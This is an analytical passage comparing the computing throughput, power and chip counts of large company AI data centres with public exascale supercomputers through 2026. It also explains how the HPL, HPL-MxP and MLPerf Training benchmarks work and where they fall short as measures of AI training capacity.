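Chip counts become misleading when companies design their own accelerators. The chief executive of Amazon Web Services said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. That is more than the 440,000 GPUs in the disclosed phases of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI estimates that the buildings then in use at the Indiana site, in New Carlisle, had a capacity of only 300,000 H100-equivalents. By that measure, a Trainium2 has about 0.6 times the throughput of an H100 and about a quarter that of a GB200 GPU.

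The location of those chips is slightly unclear. Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* describes the nearly 500,000 chips of Project Rainier, Amazon's programme for Anthropic, as spread across data centres in the United States. If some are outside Indiana, either each chip at New Carlisle must be faster to reach the site's estimated throughput, or that estimate is too high.

New Carlisle is also hard to estimate from satellite images, because AWS buildings mostly cool their chips with outside air and have no obvious fans to count. Epoch relies instead on permits, chip efficiency and third-party reports. Its estimate of 686,000 H100-equivalents for the first sixteen buildings implies about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips. SemiAnalysis expected just under a million at Amazon's largest campus, which is reasonably close given how little data supports either estimate.

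The whole site now has an estimated 818,000 H100-equivalents, or about 800 exaflop/s. Epoch AI lists only Trainium2 as the site's hardware, but it estimates nearly 40% more throughput per megawatt for the two newest buildings than for the others. Epoch uses the same higher rate for the planned buildings, which it bases on Trainium3, so it probably assumes Trainium3 chips in the newest buildings too.

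Google's Omaha building has 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which suggests between 175 and 210 megawatts of IT power under Epoch AI's usual allowance for a Google site. Its throughput is harder to estimate because it depends on which generation of TPU, Google's own chip, is installed. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, Epoch AI assumes a mixture of two generations.

Google owns none of the five largest sites, but this is weak evidence about its total capacity, because it spreads its computing over many sites. According to Epoch AI, its site in Papillion, Nebraska, was the largest in August 2024, with 80,000 H100-equivalents, before Colossus 1 overtook it weeks later. The capacity of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since then.

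### One building, one campus or several sites

Epoch AI defines a data centre as one or more buildings, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, that share a hardware owner or facility operator. The buildings need not share a network. The definition suits satellite images, which show buildings but not network cables. Figures based on it measure how much computing a company has in one place, which may be more or less than the company can use on one model.

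Amazon would fall furthest if individual buildings were ranked instead. Its eighteen buildings at New Carlisle average 45,000 H100-equivalents, while Abilene's eight average 127,000. Colossus 1 has 276,000 in a single former factory. Colossus 2 seems to have had about 556,000 in its first building in April 2026, before cooling for the second was ready.

Combining related campuses changes the ranking again. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* (2026) describes a Mississippi site with 284 megawatts and 214,000 H100-equivalents, which is probably part of Project Rainier. Together, this site and New Carlisle have 1,321 megawatts, more than Colossus 2, and slightly more throughput than Abilene.

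| | Per building (H100-equivalents) | One campus | With related sites now running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | about 556,000 (first building, April 2026) | 1,475,000 | 1,751,000 with Colossus 1 |
| Stargate Abilene | 127,000 (average) | 1,019,000 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | 45,000 (average) | 818,000 | 1,032,000 with Madison |

The total for the two Colossus sites is somewhat artificial, since Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1. SpaceX uses a different boundary, defining Colossus 2 to include data centres in both Memphis and Southaven, Mississippi. It describes them as part of one "coherent" training cluster, meaning that the chips can work closely together on the same job. In September 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues called Colossus 1 the largest fully operational single coherent cluster, setting Google aside because of its skill at training across data centres. By Epoch's estimates,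 New Carlisle already had more throughput.

Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the company's Fairwater data centres as a network of sites working on one training job. If the long-distance links are fast enough, the relevant unit for comparison is the whole network, and the Atlanta figure covers only part of it. Outsiders can't check the links' speed because the links are underground, where satellite images don't show them, and the speed is a commercial secret.

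The boundary is also hard to draw in Abilene. Lockwood reports that Microsoft has leased 700 megawatts there, on land that OpenAI and Oracle had originally planned to use. Crusoe is the developer for both projects, so counting by facility operator would eventually combine them, while counting by chip owner would keep them separate. Another Stargate site, in Shackelford County, is 20 kilometres away. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) lists it separately, with a projected capacity of 1,400 megawatts.

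Planned sites could reorder the ranking within two years. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Wisconsin site to lead in 2028 with 2,263 megawatts, ahead of an expanded New Carlisle with 1,925. Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, report that SpaceX plans about 13 gigawatts in 2027 and has 3.6 under construction. They consider the target possible and have identified sites for more than nine gigawatts, but most of that is not yet being built.

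### How much of a site trains models

The same chips can train models or run them for users (called serving or inference). The owners of these sites don't publish how they divide computing capacity between the two. Serving probably takes a substantial share of the capacity at sites that Anthropic and OpenAI use, since both companies sell heavily used products, but there is no good basis for estimating the percentage at any one site.

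Anthropic trains and deploys its Claude models on Project Rainier. Epoch AI thinks Fairwater Atlanta probably provides training capacity for OpenAI. SpaceX reports that it is training its next models, including Grok-5, on Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use the site.

Colossus may have other tenants. According to Clubic's *SpaceX : l’IA « Colossus » au cœur d’un data center géant* (2026), the start-up Reflection AI agreed to pay $150 million a month from July 2026 for GB300 chips at Colossus, up to a total of $6.3 billion. At Epoch AI's average cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, $6.3 billion would pay for about 166 megawatts of data centre. SpaceX presumably expects the rent to cover its costs, so Reflection AI's share is probably less than about an eighth of Colossus 2. The contract's price and size don't show whether Reflection AI will use the chips for training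 or serving.

Even a developer's total computing capacity for serving models depends on whether it includes chips that cloud providers use to run those models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer shares in the revenue but may be unable to move these chips to research. Counting them would raise the developer's total without raising the capacity it could use for training.

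A site's peak is therefore an upper limit on what one training run there can use, and the real amount may be much lower. Public machines also divide their capacity among users, as El Capitan's limit on ordinary jobs shows. Comparing whole machines with whole sites fairly compares their capacity, but it does not show how much computing one project receives.

### The largest sites side by side

This table has the same columns as the one for public machines, except that power is IT capacity, because these sites have no average power measurement from an HPL run. Epoch AI puts their average consumption at 60–80% of capacity. D marks a disclosed figure, E an estimate and P a plan. Throughput is for dense operations and is estimated unless marked otherwise, because even when owners disclose their chips, it has to be calculated from the number of chips and their speed.

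Much of the difference from the public machines comes from power. Colossus 2 has about 33 times the AI throughput of El Capitan, and its power capacity is about 36 times El Capitan's reported peak demand of 34.8 megawatts. Throughput per megawatt is therefore similar, at about 1.2 exaflop/s for Colossus 2 and 1.3 for El Capitan. Capacity and peak demand are not quite the same measure, but the figures suggest that Colossus 2 is faster mainly because it has more power available.

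Owners do not publish double-precision peaks for these sites. At 67 teraflop/s each, Colossus 1's 200,000 H100s and H200s would have a combined peak of about 13 exaflop/s, more than twice El Capitan's peak counting its matrix units.

| Machine | Main chip | Number of chips | FP64 peak (exaflop/s) | 16-bit peak (exaflop/s) | FP8 peak (exaflop/s) | IT power capacity (MW) | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
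| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | Nvidia GB200 and GB300 (D) | about 580,000 (E) | not published | 1,460 | 2,920 | 1,246 (E) | autumn 2025 |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI, Oracle) | Nvidia B200 and B300 (E) | about 400,000 (E) | not published | 1,010 | 2,020 | 824 (E) | half running by spring 2026 |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic, Amazon) | Amazon Trainium2 (D) | over 1 million (E) | not published | about 800 | 1,620 | 1,037 (E) | by June 2025 |
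| Prometheus (Meta) | probably Nvidia (E) | about 300,000 (E) | not published | 760 | 1,520 | 676 (E) | running by late 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | Nvidia GB200 (D) | about 305,000 (E) | not published | 760 | 1,520 | 636 (E) | running by July 2026 |
| Colossus 1 (SpaceX, rented to Anthropic) | Nvidia H100, H200 and GB200 (D) | 230,000 (D) | about 13, without the GB200s | 273 | 546 | 340 (E) | September 2024 |
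| Papillion (Google), as of August 2024 | Google TPU (E) | unknown | not published | about 80 | about 160 (8-bit) | unknown | by August 2024 |
| Stargate Shackelford (OpenAI, Oracle) | Nvidia R200 and R300 (P) | unknown | not published | unknown | 7,170 (P) | 1,400 (P) | under construction |

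## The size of the gap since 2019, and how much of it is chip count

In 2019 the known system with the most AI throughput was Summit, a public supercomputer at Oak Ridge and Frontier's predecessor. It had 27,648 Nvidia V100s with a 16-bit peak of 125 teraflop/s each, or 3.46 exaflop/s in all. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s and 198 exaflop/s, 57 times as much. A footnote by Pilz and colleagues gives Summit 35 exaflop/s, ten times too much, but the error does not affect their results. Their table of leading systems has the right figure, and they describe Colossus as over 50 times as fast.

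Colossus had 7.2 times as many chips as Summit, and each was 7.9 times as fast. El Capitan, by then the leading public machine, had only 1.6 times as many chips as Summit, but each was 7.8 times as fast. Public and private buyers had gained about equally from better chips, so the difference between Colossus and El Capitan came from the number of chips. Budgets are an obvious reason, since Colossus's hardware cost an estimated $7 billion and El Capitan about $600 million.

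### When companies took the lead

The companies' lead is recent. In November 2023, Frontier still had slightly more 16-bit throughput than Microsoft's Eagle, the largest company system in Epoch AI's dataset at the time. The table shows the leading known machine on each side from then on.

| Date | Public machine | Chips | 16-bit peak (exaflop/s) | Company machine | Chips | 16-bit peak (exaflop/s) | Public as % of company |
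|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Frontier | 39,424 | 15.1 | Microsoft Eagle | 14,400 | 14.2 | 106 |
| June 2024 | Aurora | 63,744 | 29.2 | Meta GenAI 2024a | 24,576 | 24.3 | 120 |
| September 2024 | Aurora | 63,744 | 29.2 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 99 | 30 |
| November 2024 | El Capitan | 44,544 | 43.7 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 99 | 44 |
| March 2025 | El Capitan | 44,544 | 43.7 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 198 | 22 |
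| October 2025 | El Capitan | 44,544 | 43.7 | Fairwater Atlanta | about 146,000 | 366 | 12 |
| December 2026 | El Capitan | 44,544 | 43.7 | Colossus 2 | about 580,000 | 1,460 | 3 |

Until mid-2024 the public machines led because they had more chips. Frontier had 2.7 times as many as Eagle, and Aurora had 2.6 times as many as the Meta cluster, which more than made up for their slower speed per chip. Colossus reversed this within a few months. El Capitan then went from 44% of Colossus's throughput to 22% in about three months, without any change to El Capitan itself, because xAI doubled the number of chips in Colossus.

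These are only the systems that outsiders know about. Pilz and colleagues found a matching system for only about half of the 25 largest AI training runs, so a company may have passed Frontier or Aurora earlier without announcing it.

The June 2024 row also differs from their account, which puts Meta in the lead that month. Their dataset seems to undercount Aurora by a factor of about nine. In it, 69,000 of AMD's MI250X chips account for 2.5% of all 16-bit throughput, but 64,000 Intel chips, nearly all of them Aurora's, account for only 0.3%. If the dataset counts each AMD chip at its advertised 383 teraflop/s, it counts each Intel chip at only about 50. That is close to the Intel chip's theoretical double-precision peak, so someone may have entered the figure for the wrong number format. At 29.2 exaflop/s, Aurora was ahead of Meta's cluster, although only early users could run programs on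 Aurora.

### How fast each side grew

Pilz and colleagues collected 825 entries from company announcements, TOP500 lists, records of published AI models and automated web searches. A system qualified if it had chips suited to AI work and, when it began operating, at least 1% of the throughput of the leading system at the time. They removed entries that failed this test, along with possible duplicates, planned systems and doubtful cases. That left 470 systems, 389 of which started in 2019 or later. They calculated growth rates from far fewer systems, using 57 for the overall trend, each of which ranked among the world's ten fastest at 16-bit precision when it started.

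Between 2019 and March 2025, the throughput of leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year (90% confidence interval 2.5 to 2.9), compared with 1.9 (1.6 to 2.2) for leading public systems. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time (p = 0.022). Compounded over six years, the central estimates imply that company systems grew eight or nine times as much as public ones. This factor is very uncertain, since combining opposite ends of the two intervals gives anything from about two to about forty.

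Among systems that support 8-bit arithmetic, a series that starts in July 2021, throughput per chip grew by a factor of 1.48 a year in both company and public systems, but the number of chips grew by 2.14 a year in leading company systems and 1.20 in public ones. The interval for the public figure runs from 0.96 to 1.49, so the data are compatible with no growth in public chip numbers. The result is similar when each system is measured at its fastest rate in any format from 8 to 32 bits. Public systems then improved slightly faster per chip than company systems, by a factor of 1.75 a year against 1.65, but their chip numbers grew by 1.11 a year against 1.83.

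This is good evidence that public machines did not fall behind by choosing chips that improved more slowly. It is weaker evidence about how good their chips were at the start, because a sector can buy chips that improve at the same rate as everyone else's and still be a generation behind throughout.

Undercounting Aurora lowers the estimated public growth rate, but starting in 2019 probably raises it, because the regression omits Summit, which opened in 2018 and was far ahead of most machines that followed. From Summit in January 2019 to El Capitan in November 2024, the throughput of the fastest public machine grew by a factor of only about 1.5 a year. This is close to the long-run rate of 1.45 that Pilz and colleagues cite for the double-precision speed of the TOP500's leading machine.

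Continuing the trends from Colossus, they expected the leading system of June 2026 to have 300,000 chips, reach 500 exaflop/s and need 600 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that by July, Colossus 2 had 440,000 GPUs, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s or about 1,100 exaflop/s. The performance forecast was therefore too low by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* was much closer, forecasting 1.4 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 in 2026, compared with a current estimate of 1.475 million.

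Public machines have fallen short of their trend. If the leading machine's performance had kept growing 1.9 times a year, it would have reached about 160 exaflop/s by late 2026. JUPITER is slower than El Capitan at 16 bits, and LineShine almost certainly is too. But public exascale machines arrive years apart, so a single new one could end a two-year pause.

### Who owns the total

Companies also built many more systems, so the leading machines account for only part of the change. In Epoch AI's dataset, total throughput grew by a factor of 2.7 a year for private systems and 1.8 for public ones. The private share of the total rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025.

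The public share in 2025 is about 15% in the full paper and 20% in a workshop abstract by Pilz and colleagues. The difference probably comes from the paper's third category, which covers systems with both public and private owners, and company projects that got more than a quarter of their money from a government. The private share is 80% and the public share 15%, which leaves about 5% for this category. Adding that to the public share gives 20%.

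A more serious problem is that the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and covers it unevenly. It includes between 20% and 37% of all H100s made by the end of 2024, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. It has 43% of Meta's H100s, 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. Governments usually publish what they buy, and El Capitan alone accounts for about 60% of the dataset's MI300-series chips, although AMD may have shipped 400,000.

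The true public share is probably lower than 15%. The dataset covers 10–20% of the world's capacity, and public systems make up 15% of that sample. If the dataset included every public system, their share of the world's capacity would be between 1.5% and 3%, which is a rough lower bound. The dataset can't be that complete, since Chinese institutions stopped submitting machines to the TOP500 in 2022.

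Two other errors make the public share look too small. Counting Aurora at its 16-bit speed would raise the share from 15% to about 17%. The 1% rule also leaves out small machines, and its threshold rises as the leading system grows. By March 2025 the threshold was about 2,000 H100-equivalents. A hundred university clusters with 500 H100s each would all be excluded, yet together they would have more AI throughput than El Capitan. The rule also excludes small corporate clusters, so its net effect on the public share is hard to judge.

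The decline in the ratio of public to private throughput is better established than the ratio itself. The dataset had 1.5 units of public throughput for every private unit in 2019 and 0.19 in 2025, a fall by a factor of eight. If the dataset missed nine-tenths of company capacity in both years, both ratios would be ten times too high, but the factor of eight would stay the same. Only a change in coverage over time would alter it. If companies have become more secretive since 2019, the real fall was larger.

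### Splitting the gap into chips and speed per chip

The ratio of two machines' peak throughputs is the ratio of their chip counts times the ratio of their speeds per chip. El Capitan has 22.3% as many chips as Colossus had in March 2025, and each chip has 99.1% of an H100's peak 16-bit speed, so the machine's peak throughput is 22.1% of Colossus's. Frontier has 19.7% as many chips as Colossus had, each with 38.7% of an H100's speed, which gives 7.6%. Pilz and colleagues use a slightly lower chip count for Frontier, which gives 7.3%.

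Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so each factor accounts for a definite share of the gap. For example, a machine with half as many chips, each half as fast, has a quarter of the throughput, and each factor explains half of the gap. The next table applies this to all four accelerator machines. JUPITER's count of 23,536 superchips comes from Epoch AI's dataset, which derives it from the core counts in the machine's TOP500 entry.

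| Compared with Colossus in March 2025 | Number of chips | 16-bit speed per chip | 16-bit throughput | Part of the 16-bit gap due to chip count | FP8 throughput | Part of the FP8 gap due to chip count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 22% | 99% | 22% | 99% | 22% | 99% |
| Aurora | 32% | 46% | 15% | 60% | 7% | 44% |
| JUPITER | 12% | 100% | 12% | 100% | 12% | 100% |
| Frontier | 20% | 39% | 8% | 63% | 4% | 50% |

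For El Capitan and JUPITER, the number of chips explains practically the whole gap at 16 and 8 bits, because their chips are either H100s or from the same generation. This is true even though both machines were built for double-precision science.

Aurora and Frontier also lose a lot of throughput to slower chips. Frontier's chips are older, and a power limit slows Aurora's. At its nominal speed of 734 teraflop/s per GPU, Aurora would have had 24% of Colossus's throughput, and chip count would explain about 80% of the gap. Even so, more chips would have helped both machines more than faster chips. Frontier would have about 39 exaflop/s with H100s in place of its MI250Xs, and about 77 exaflop/s with 200,000 MI250Xs.

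Frontier and Aurora don't support FP8, so the table lists them at their 16-bit speed, while Colossus's speed doubles. Chip count then explains only half of Frontier's gap and less than half of Aurora's. This is the least favourable comparison for the two machines, and it matters only to developers who train in FP8. With 8-bit integers, which mainly help to run finished models, Aurora would reach about 14% of Colossus's 8-bit peak.

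The split between chip count and speed per chip also depends on what counts as one chip. Software treats each die in Frontier as a separate GPU. Counted that way, Frontier has 39% as many chips as Colossus, and each is 19% as fast. Frontier's total throughput is still 7.6% of Colossus's, but the share of the gap explained by chip count drops from 63% to 36%. It is therefore uncertain whether chip count or speed per chip matters more for Frontier.

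### The gap in late 2026

Colossus 2 has widened the gap because it has more chips than Colossus 1 and each of its Blackwell GPUs is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. The power shares in this table are relative to Colossus 2's estimated IT capacity of 1,246 megawatts. They use reported figures of 34.8 megawatts for El Capitan, 29 for Frontier and 18 for JUPITER, and the 42.5-megawatt limit of Aurora's nodes.

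| Compared with Colossus 2 | Number of chips | 16-bit speed per chip | 16-bit throughput | Part of the gap due to chip count | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 7.7% | 39% | 3.0% | 73% | 2.8% |
| Aurora | 11% | 18% | 2.0% | 57% | 3.4% |
| JUPITER | 4.1% | 40% | 1.6% | 78% | 1.4% |
| Frontier | 6.8% | 15% | 1.0% | 59% | 2.3% |

El Capitan's chips now run at about 39% of the speed of the newest private ones, the same ratio as Frontier's chips to the H100. Chip age therefore accounts for about a quarter of the gap, which less than two years earlier came almost entirely from chip count. The shift occurred because a public machine keeps the same chips for years while the leading company site changes every few months, and it does not depend on El Capitan's double-precision hardware.

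El Capitan, JUPITER, Frontier and Aurora together have less than 8% of Colossus 2's 16-bit throughput. LineShine would add less than one percentage point if its peak is around 11 exaflop/s. El Capitan's and JUPITER's shares are the same in FP8, while Frontier's halves to about 0.5% and Aurora's to about 1%.

The percentage is somewhat uncertain because it depends on how much of Colossus 2 counts as one machine. Epoch AI's August estimate for Colossus 2, 1.11 million H100-equivalents, would put El Capitan at 4%. If only the first building counts, with its 556,000 H100-equivalents, the figure is 8%. Both are well below the 22% El Capitan had in March 2025.

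El Capitan is no longer large even among second-rank AI sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Horinger is probably larger than El Capitan, though the comparison is loose because the estimate uses H100-equivalents based on 8-bit speed, while El Capitan's figure is for 16-bit.

### Power as a measure of size

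Power is a useful check on chip counts because it doesn't depend on how a manufacturer packages its silicon. A Blackwell GPU consists of two dies, so some of its speed advantage over an H100 comes from having more silicon in one package. The number of chips accounts for 78% of JUPITER's gap with Colossus 2 if each GPU counts as one chip, but 94% if each die does.

Power figures also suggest that size explains most of the gap. El Capitan's and JUPITER's shares of Colossus 2's reported power nearly match their shares of its throughput, so by this measure installation size explains their whole gap. The same logarithmic split attributes 82% of Frontier's gap and 86% of Aurora's to size, compared with 59% and 57% when size is measured by chip count. Chip counts understate the difference in size because Colossus 2 has about 2.1 kilowatts of IT capacity per GPU, while El Capitan's peak demand is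 less than 0.8 kilowatts per chip.

El Capitan seems much more power-efficient than the first Colossus. Epoch AI lists Colossus at 280 megawatts, a little below the 300 in the paper. At 280 megawatts, its 198 exaflop/s works out to 0.7 exaflop/s per megawatt, compared with almost 1.3 for El Capitan at its reported peak of 34.8 megawatts. An 80% advantage is suspiciously large, since the two machines' chips have nearly equal 16-bit speed.

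Much of the difference between the two power figures probably comes from how they are obtained. Livermore can measure the power El Capitan draws. The figure for Colossus, 1.4 kilowatts per chip, matches a calculation from the chips' maximum ratings and describes the supply a site would need if everything ran at full power.

Epoch AI's dataset lists JUPITER, which uses the same generation of Nvidia chip as Colossus, at 18 megawatts of reported power but 33 megawatts of calculated power. If Colossus also drew 55% of its calculated power, it would need about 153 megawatts and perform 1.3 exaflop/s per megawatt, the same as El Capitan. Scaling El Capitan's listed average power up to peak site demand, as Pilz and colleagues do for TOP500 entries, also narrows the difference in efficiency. El Capitan would then draw about 49 megawatts and perform 0.9 exaflop/s per megawatt, only about 25% better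 than Colossus.

Some of El Capitan's advantage may be real. El Capitan and JUPITER both use chips that pair a CPU closely with a GPU, so each node needs fewer separate parts. Both machines reportedly use 0.76 to 0.79 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the computing equipment. xAI had little reason to publish the actual power draw of its H100 servers, so the true difference is unknown.

The same problem affects the comparison with Colossus 2, but here it probably favors El Capitan. If Colossus 2 draws 60–80% of its capacity on average, it has 1.5 to 2 exaflop/s per megawatt used, compared with El Capitan's 1.5 per megawatt of average power on HPL. The newer chips are therefore probably somewhat more efficient, but not nearly enough to explain a 33-fold difference in throughput.

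## Benchmark results and the private machines missing from them

The gaps calculated so far are based on peak throughput, whereas benchmarks measure speed on a set problem. The public exascale machines have results on HPL and HPL-MxP, which both solve equations, while companies have results on MLPerf Training, which times the training of AI models. Hardly any large machine has both kinds of result, so benchmarks are of limited use for measuring the gap between public and private machines.

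### What HPL computes

HPL solves a very large set of linear equations, Ax = b, in which A is a square table of random coefficients with n rows. The method is a systematic version of the school technique of eliminating one unknown at a time. It splits A into two triangular matrices, L and U (LU factorisation), after which finding x takes little extra work. The program also swaps rows as it goes, so that it never has to divide by a number close to zero. The score is a standard count of operations divided by the time taken:

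(2/3 n³ + 3/2 n²) ÷ seconds

Owners can choose the number of rows in the matrix, n. They choose a large n because the arithmetic grows with n³ while the data grow only with n². A matrix that filled the memory of El Capitan's 45,000 chips would have about 27 million rows, and solving it at the machine's official speed would take about two hours.

HPL rewards double precision because its rules require 64-bit arithmetic throughout. The program also checks the answer by putting x back into the equations. *Rules*, the official instructions for HPL-MxP, gives the test that both benchmarks use:

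‖Ax − b‖ ÷ (‖A‖ ‖x‖ + ‖b‖) ÷ (n × 2⁻⁵³) must not exceed 16

The double bars denote the size of a matrix or a list of numbers. For a matrix with 27 million rows, the relative error must stay below about 5 × 10⁻⁸. Rounding a single number to FP16 can cause an error ten thousand times as large. The 16-bit circuits that perform most of the arithmetic in AI training therefore contribute nothing to an ordinary HPL run.

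In November 2026, LineShine led the HPL ranking with 2.198 exaflop/s, followed by El Capitan with 1.809, Frontier with 1.353, Aurora with 1.012 and JUPITER with 1.000. This order is a poor guide to AI throughput. Frontier has three-quarters of El Capitan's HPL score but about a third of its 16-bit peak, and JUPITER ranks last of the five although its 16-bit peak is higher than Frontier's.

### HPL-MxP, step by step

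HPL-MxP starts from the same kind of equations and must pass the same accuracy test, but most of the work can be in low precision. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, describe the procedure:

1. The program generates a matrix in which each diagonal entry is large compared with the rest of its row. Such a matrix is safe to factorise without swapping rows.
2. It may rescale the numbers to fit the narrow range of a 16-bit format. The time this takes counts towards the total.
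3. It factorises the matrix into L and U in low precision. A typical program multiplies in 16 bits, adds up the products in 32 bits and does some smaller steps entirely in 32 bits.
4. It uses L and U to compute a first, rough answer.
5. It measures in 64-bit arithmetic how far this answer is from satisfying the equations, uses L and U again to estimate a correction, and repeats. A run that needs more than 50 repetitions is invalid.

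To see why this works, suppose a machine has to solve 3x = 1 but can store the inverse of 3 only as 0.33. Its first answer is 0.33, and three times that is 0.01 short of 1. Multiplying the shortfall by the stored inverse gives a correction of 0.0033 and a new answer of 0.3333. The next round gives 0.333333. Each round adds two correct digits, even though the inverse never improves, because the machine computes the shortfall accurately. HPL-MxP programs usually use GMRES, a more robust method that combines the information from successive rounds.

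Each round of refinement takes a few times n² operations, so for a matrix with ten million rows, even 50 rounds would add less than 0.01% to the operation count. Refinement takes a larger share of the running time, because 64-bit work is slower and spends longer waiting for memory, but factorisation still takes most of it.

The final score uses the same operation count as HPL, whatever arithmetic the machine actually did. It therefore shows how fast the machine would have to run HPL to solve a problem of that size in the same time. Dongarra and Luszczek point out that these are not floating-point operations per second in the traditional sense, because the number formats differ from stage to stage.

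In *HPL-MxP*, Lockwood criticises the benchmark for using matrices that are easier to solve than HPL's and for leaving out the row swaps, which saves communication between nodes. Lockwood argues that the score mostly measures matrix-unit throughput in whatever format the programmer picked. Factorising in FP8 instead of FP16 would roughly double the score for the same answer. According to Lockwood, FP8 entries began to appear around November 2025 and distorted the ranking, after which the organisers required at least 16 bits. Dongarra and Luszczek had already given FP16 as the minimum in September 2025, so the organisers may mostly have been enforcing an existing rule.

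HPL-MxP requires at least 16-bit precision, so it is a reasonable check on the 16-bit peaks used here. For the same reason, its scores don't reflect the fast FP8 arithmetic that some chips support, including those in El Capitan and JUPITER.

### The scores against 16-bit peaks

El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier were the top three in November 2026, with 16.7, 11.6 and 11.4 exaflop/s, according to *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* in the Russian trade journal Открытые системы (2026). LineShine had entered in fourth place in June with 7.92 exaflop/s.

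JUPITER ranked fourth in November 2025, according to TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System* (2025). CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank, came fifth with 3.3 exaflop/s. LineShine then took fourth place, so JUPITER's score probably lies between 3.3 and 7.92 exaflop/s.

| Machine | HPL (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP ÷ HPL | 16-bit peak (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP as share of 16-bit peak |
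|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 | 43.7–45.2 | 37–38% |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 29.2 | 40% |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 | 15.1 | 75% |
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 | perhaps 11 | perhaps 70% |
| JUPITER | 1.000 | 3.3–7.9 | 3.3–7.9 | about 24 | 14–33% |

CHIE-4 is missing from the table because TOP500's announcement doesn't include the chip count needed to calculate its peak. LineShine's percentage is unreliable because its 16-bit peak is a rough guess. Aurora's run used about nine-tenths of its nodes, and its score is 45% of those nodes' combined peak.

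Frontier has the oldest chips of the five machines, yet it reaches twice the fraction of its peak that El Capitan does. Each of El Capitan's chips has 2.6 times the 16-bit peak of one of Frontier's but delivers only about 1.3 times as much on HPL-MxP. The most likely reason is that the rest of the machine did not speed up as much as the chips. Both machines use the Slingshot-11 network and do part of the work in longer number formats, so when the 16-bit multiplications take less time, everything else takes up a larger share of the run. Less mature software for the newer machine could also explain some of the difference.

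The shortfall is relevant to AI training, which also consists mostly of low-precision matrix multiplication spread over thousands of chips. El Capitan's score shows that its chips can deliver at least 16.7 exaflop/s when working together on a demanding problem. Its 38% utilisation is close to the 40% that Pilz and colleagues assume for training.

That match could easily be a coincidence, though, so Frontier's 75% is no reason to expect 75% utilisation in training. HPL-MxP factorises one enormous matrix, and the part left to work on shrinks as the run proceeds. Training multiplies many smaller matrices, runs other operations between them that depend more on memory speed, and regularly combines the results from all the chips. The two place different demands on the network, so a machine could do well at one and badly at the other. A large training run also lasts for weeks and has to keep going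 when chips fail, whereas El Capitan, at its official speed, would finish a 27-million-row HPL-MxP problem in about 13 minutes.

### MLPerf Training

MLPerf Training measures AI training more directly. MLCommons, an industry consortium, specifies a model, a dataset and a quality target, and entrants report how long their system takes to reach the target. Random choices in training make the times vary, so entrants repeat each run several times, drop the fastest and slowest, and average the rest. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* puts the remaining uncertainty at very roughly 5% for most of the tests.

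The largest entry in the November 2026 MLPerf round used 10,240 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs to train DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. NVIDIA (2026) reports that this was the fastest result for that model. At 2.5 petaflop/s per GPU, the cluster had a 16-bit peak of about 26 exaflop/s, slightly more than JUPITER's. It was less than 2% of the size of Colossus 2, one of the largest private sites.

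In smaller entries from the same round, systems with 1,024 GPUs trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target in 8.03 minutes using Nvidia's GB300 and in 4.14 minutes using its newer generation, Vera Rubin.

Bigger clusters get less out of each chip on this test. In the June round, according to NVIDIA (2026), 8,192 GB300s reached the DeepSeek-V3 target in 2.02 minutes. That was four times as fast as the 8.03-minute run, but it used eight times as many GPUs. Better software in the later round may account for some of the lost efficiency. The task is also very small for so many chips, since the 8.03-minute run used only about 137 GPU-hours. A full training run has far more work to divide among the chips, so this test probably overstates the loss for real projects.

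Chip makers, server makers and cloud companies submit most of the results. MLCommons (2025) lists 20 entrants for the June 2025 round, including AMD, Nvidia, Dell, Google Cloud, Oracle and CoreWeave. In November 2026 Google (2026) published ten results, some on its own TPUs and some on Nvidia GPUs. Fast benchmark times help these organisations sell hardware or rent it out. The 2025 list does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI or any national laboratory.

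The latest result from a national laboratory seems to date from November 2023, in MLPerf HPC, a separate benchmark suite that used scientific AI models. MLCommons (2023) lists eight participants, including Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Japan's RIKEN and the Texas Advanced Computing Center. None of them runs an exascale machine. Berkeley's entry used Perlmutter, a smaller GPU machine. NERSC, which operates Perlmutter, reported that the machine trained a catalyst chemistry model 5.3 times as fast as in the laboratory's earlier entry, and a cosmology model twice as fast.

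Those times can't be compared with the 2026 results because the models are different. The recent entries also include no close equivalent of El Capitan's chip, the MI300A. In its statement in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), AMD highlights the MI350 series, which is a later generation. So no recent test compares an exascale machine and a company cluster training the same model. A laboratory could run the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark on about a thousand of its chips in an afternoon, once it had adapted the software.

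### Why company clusters stay off the TOP500

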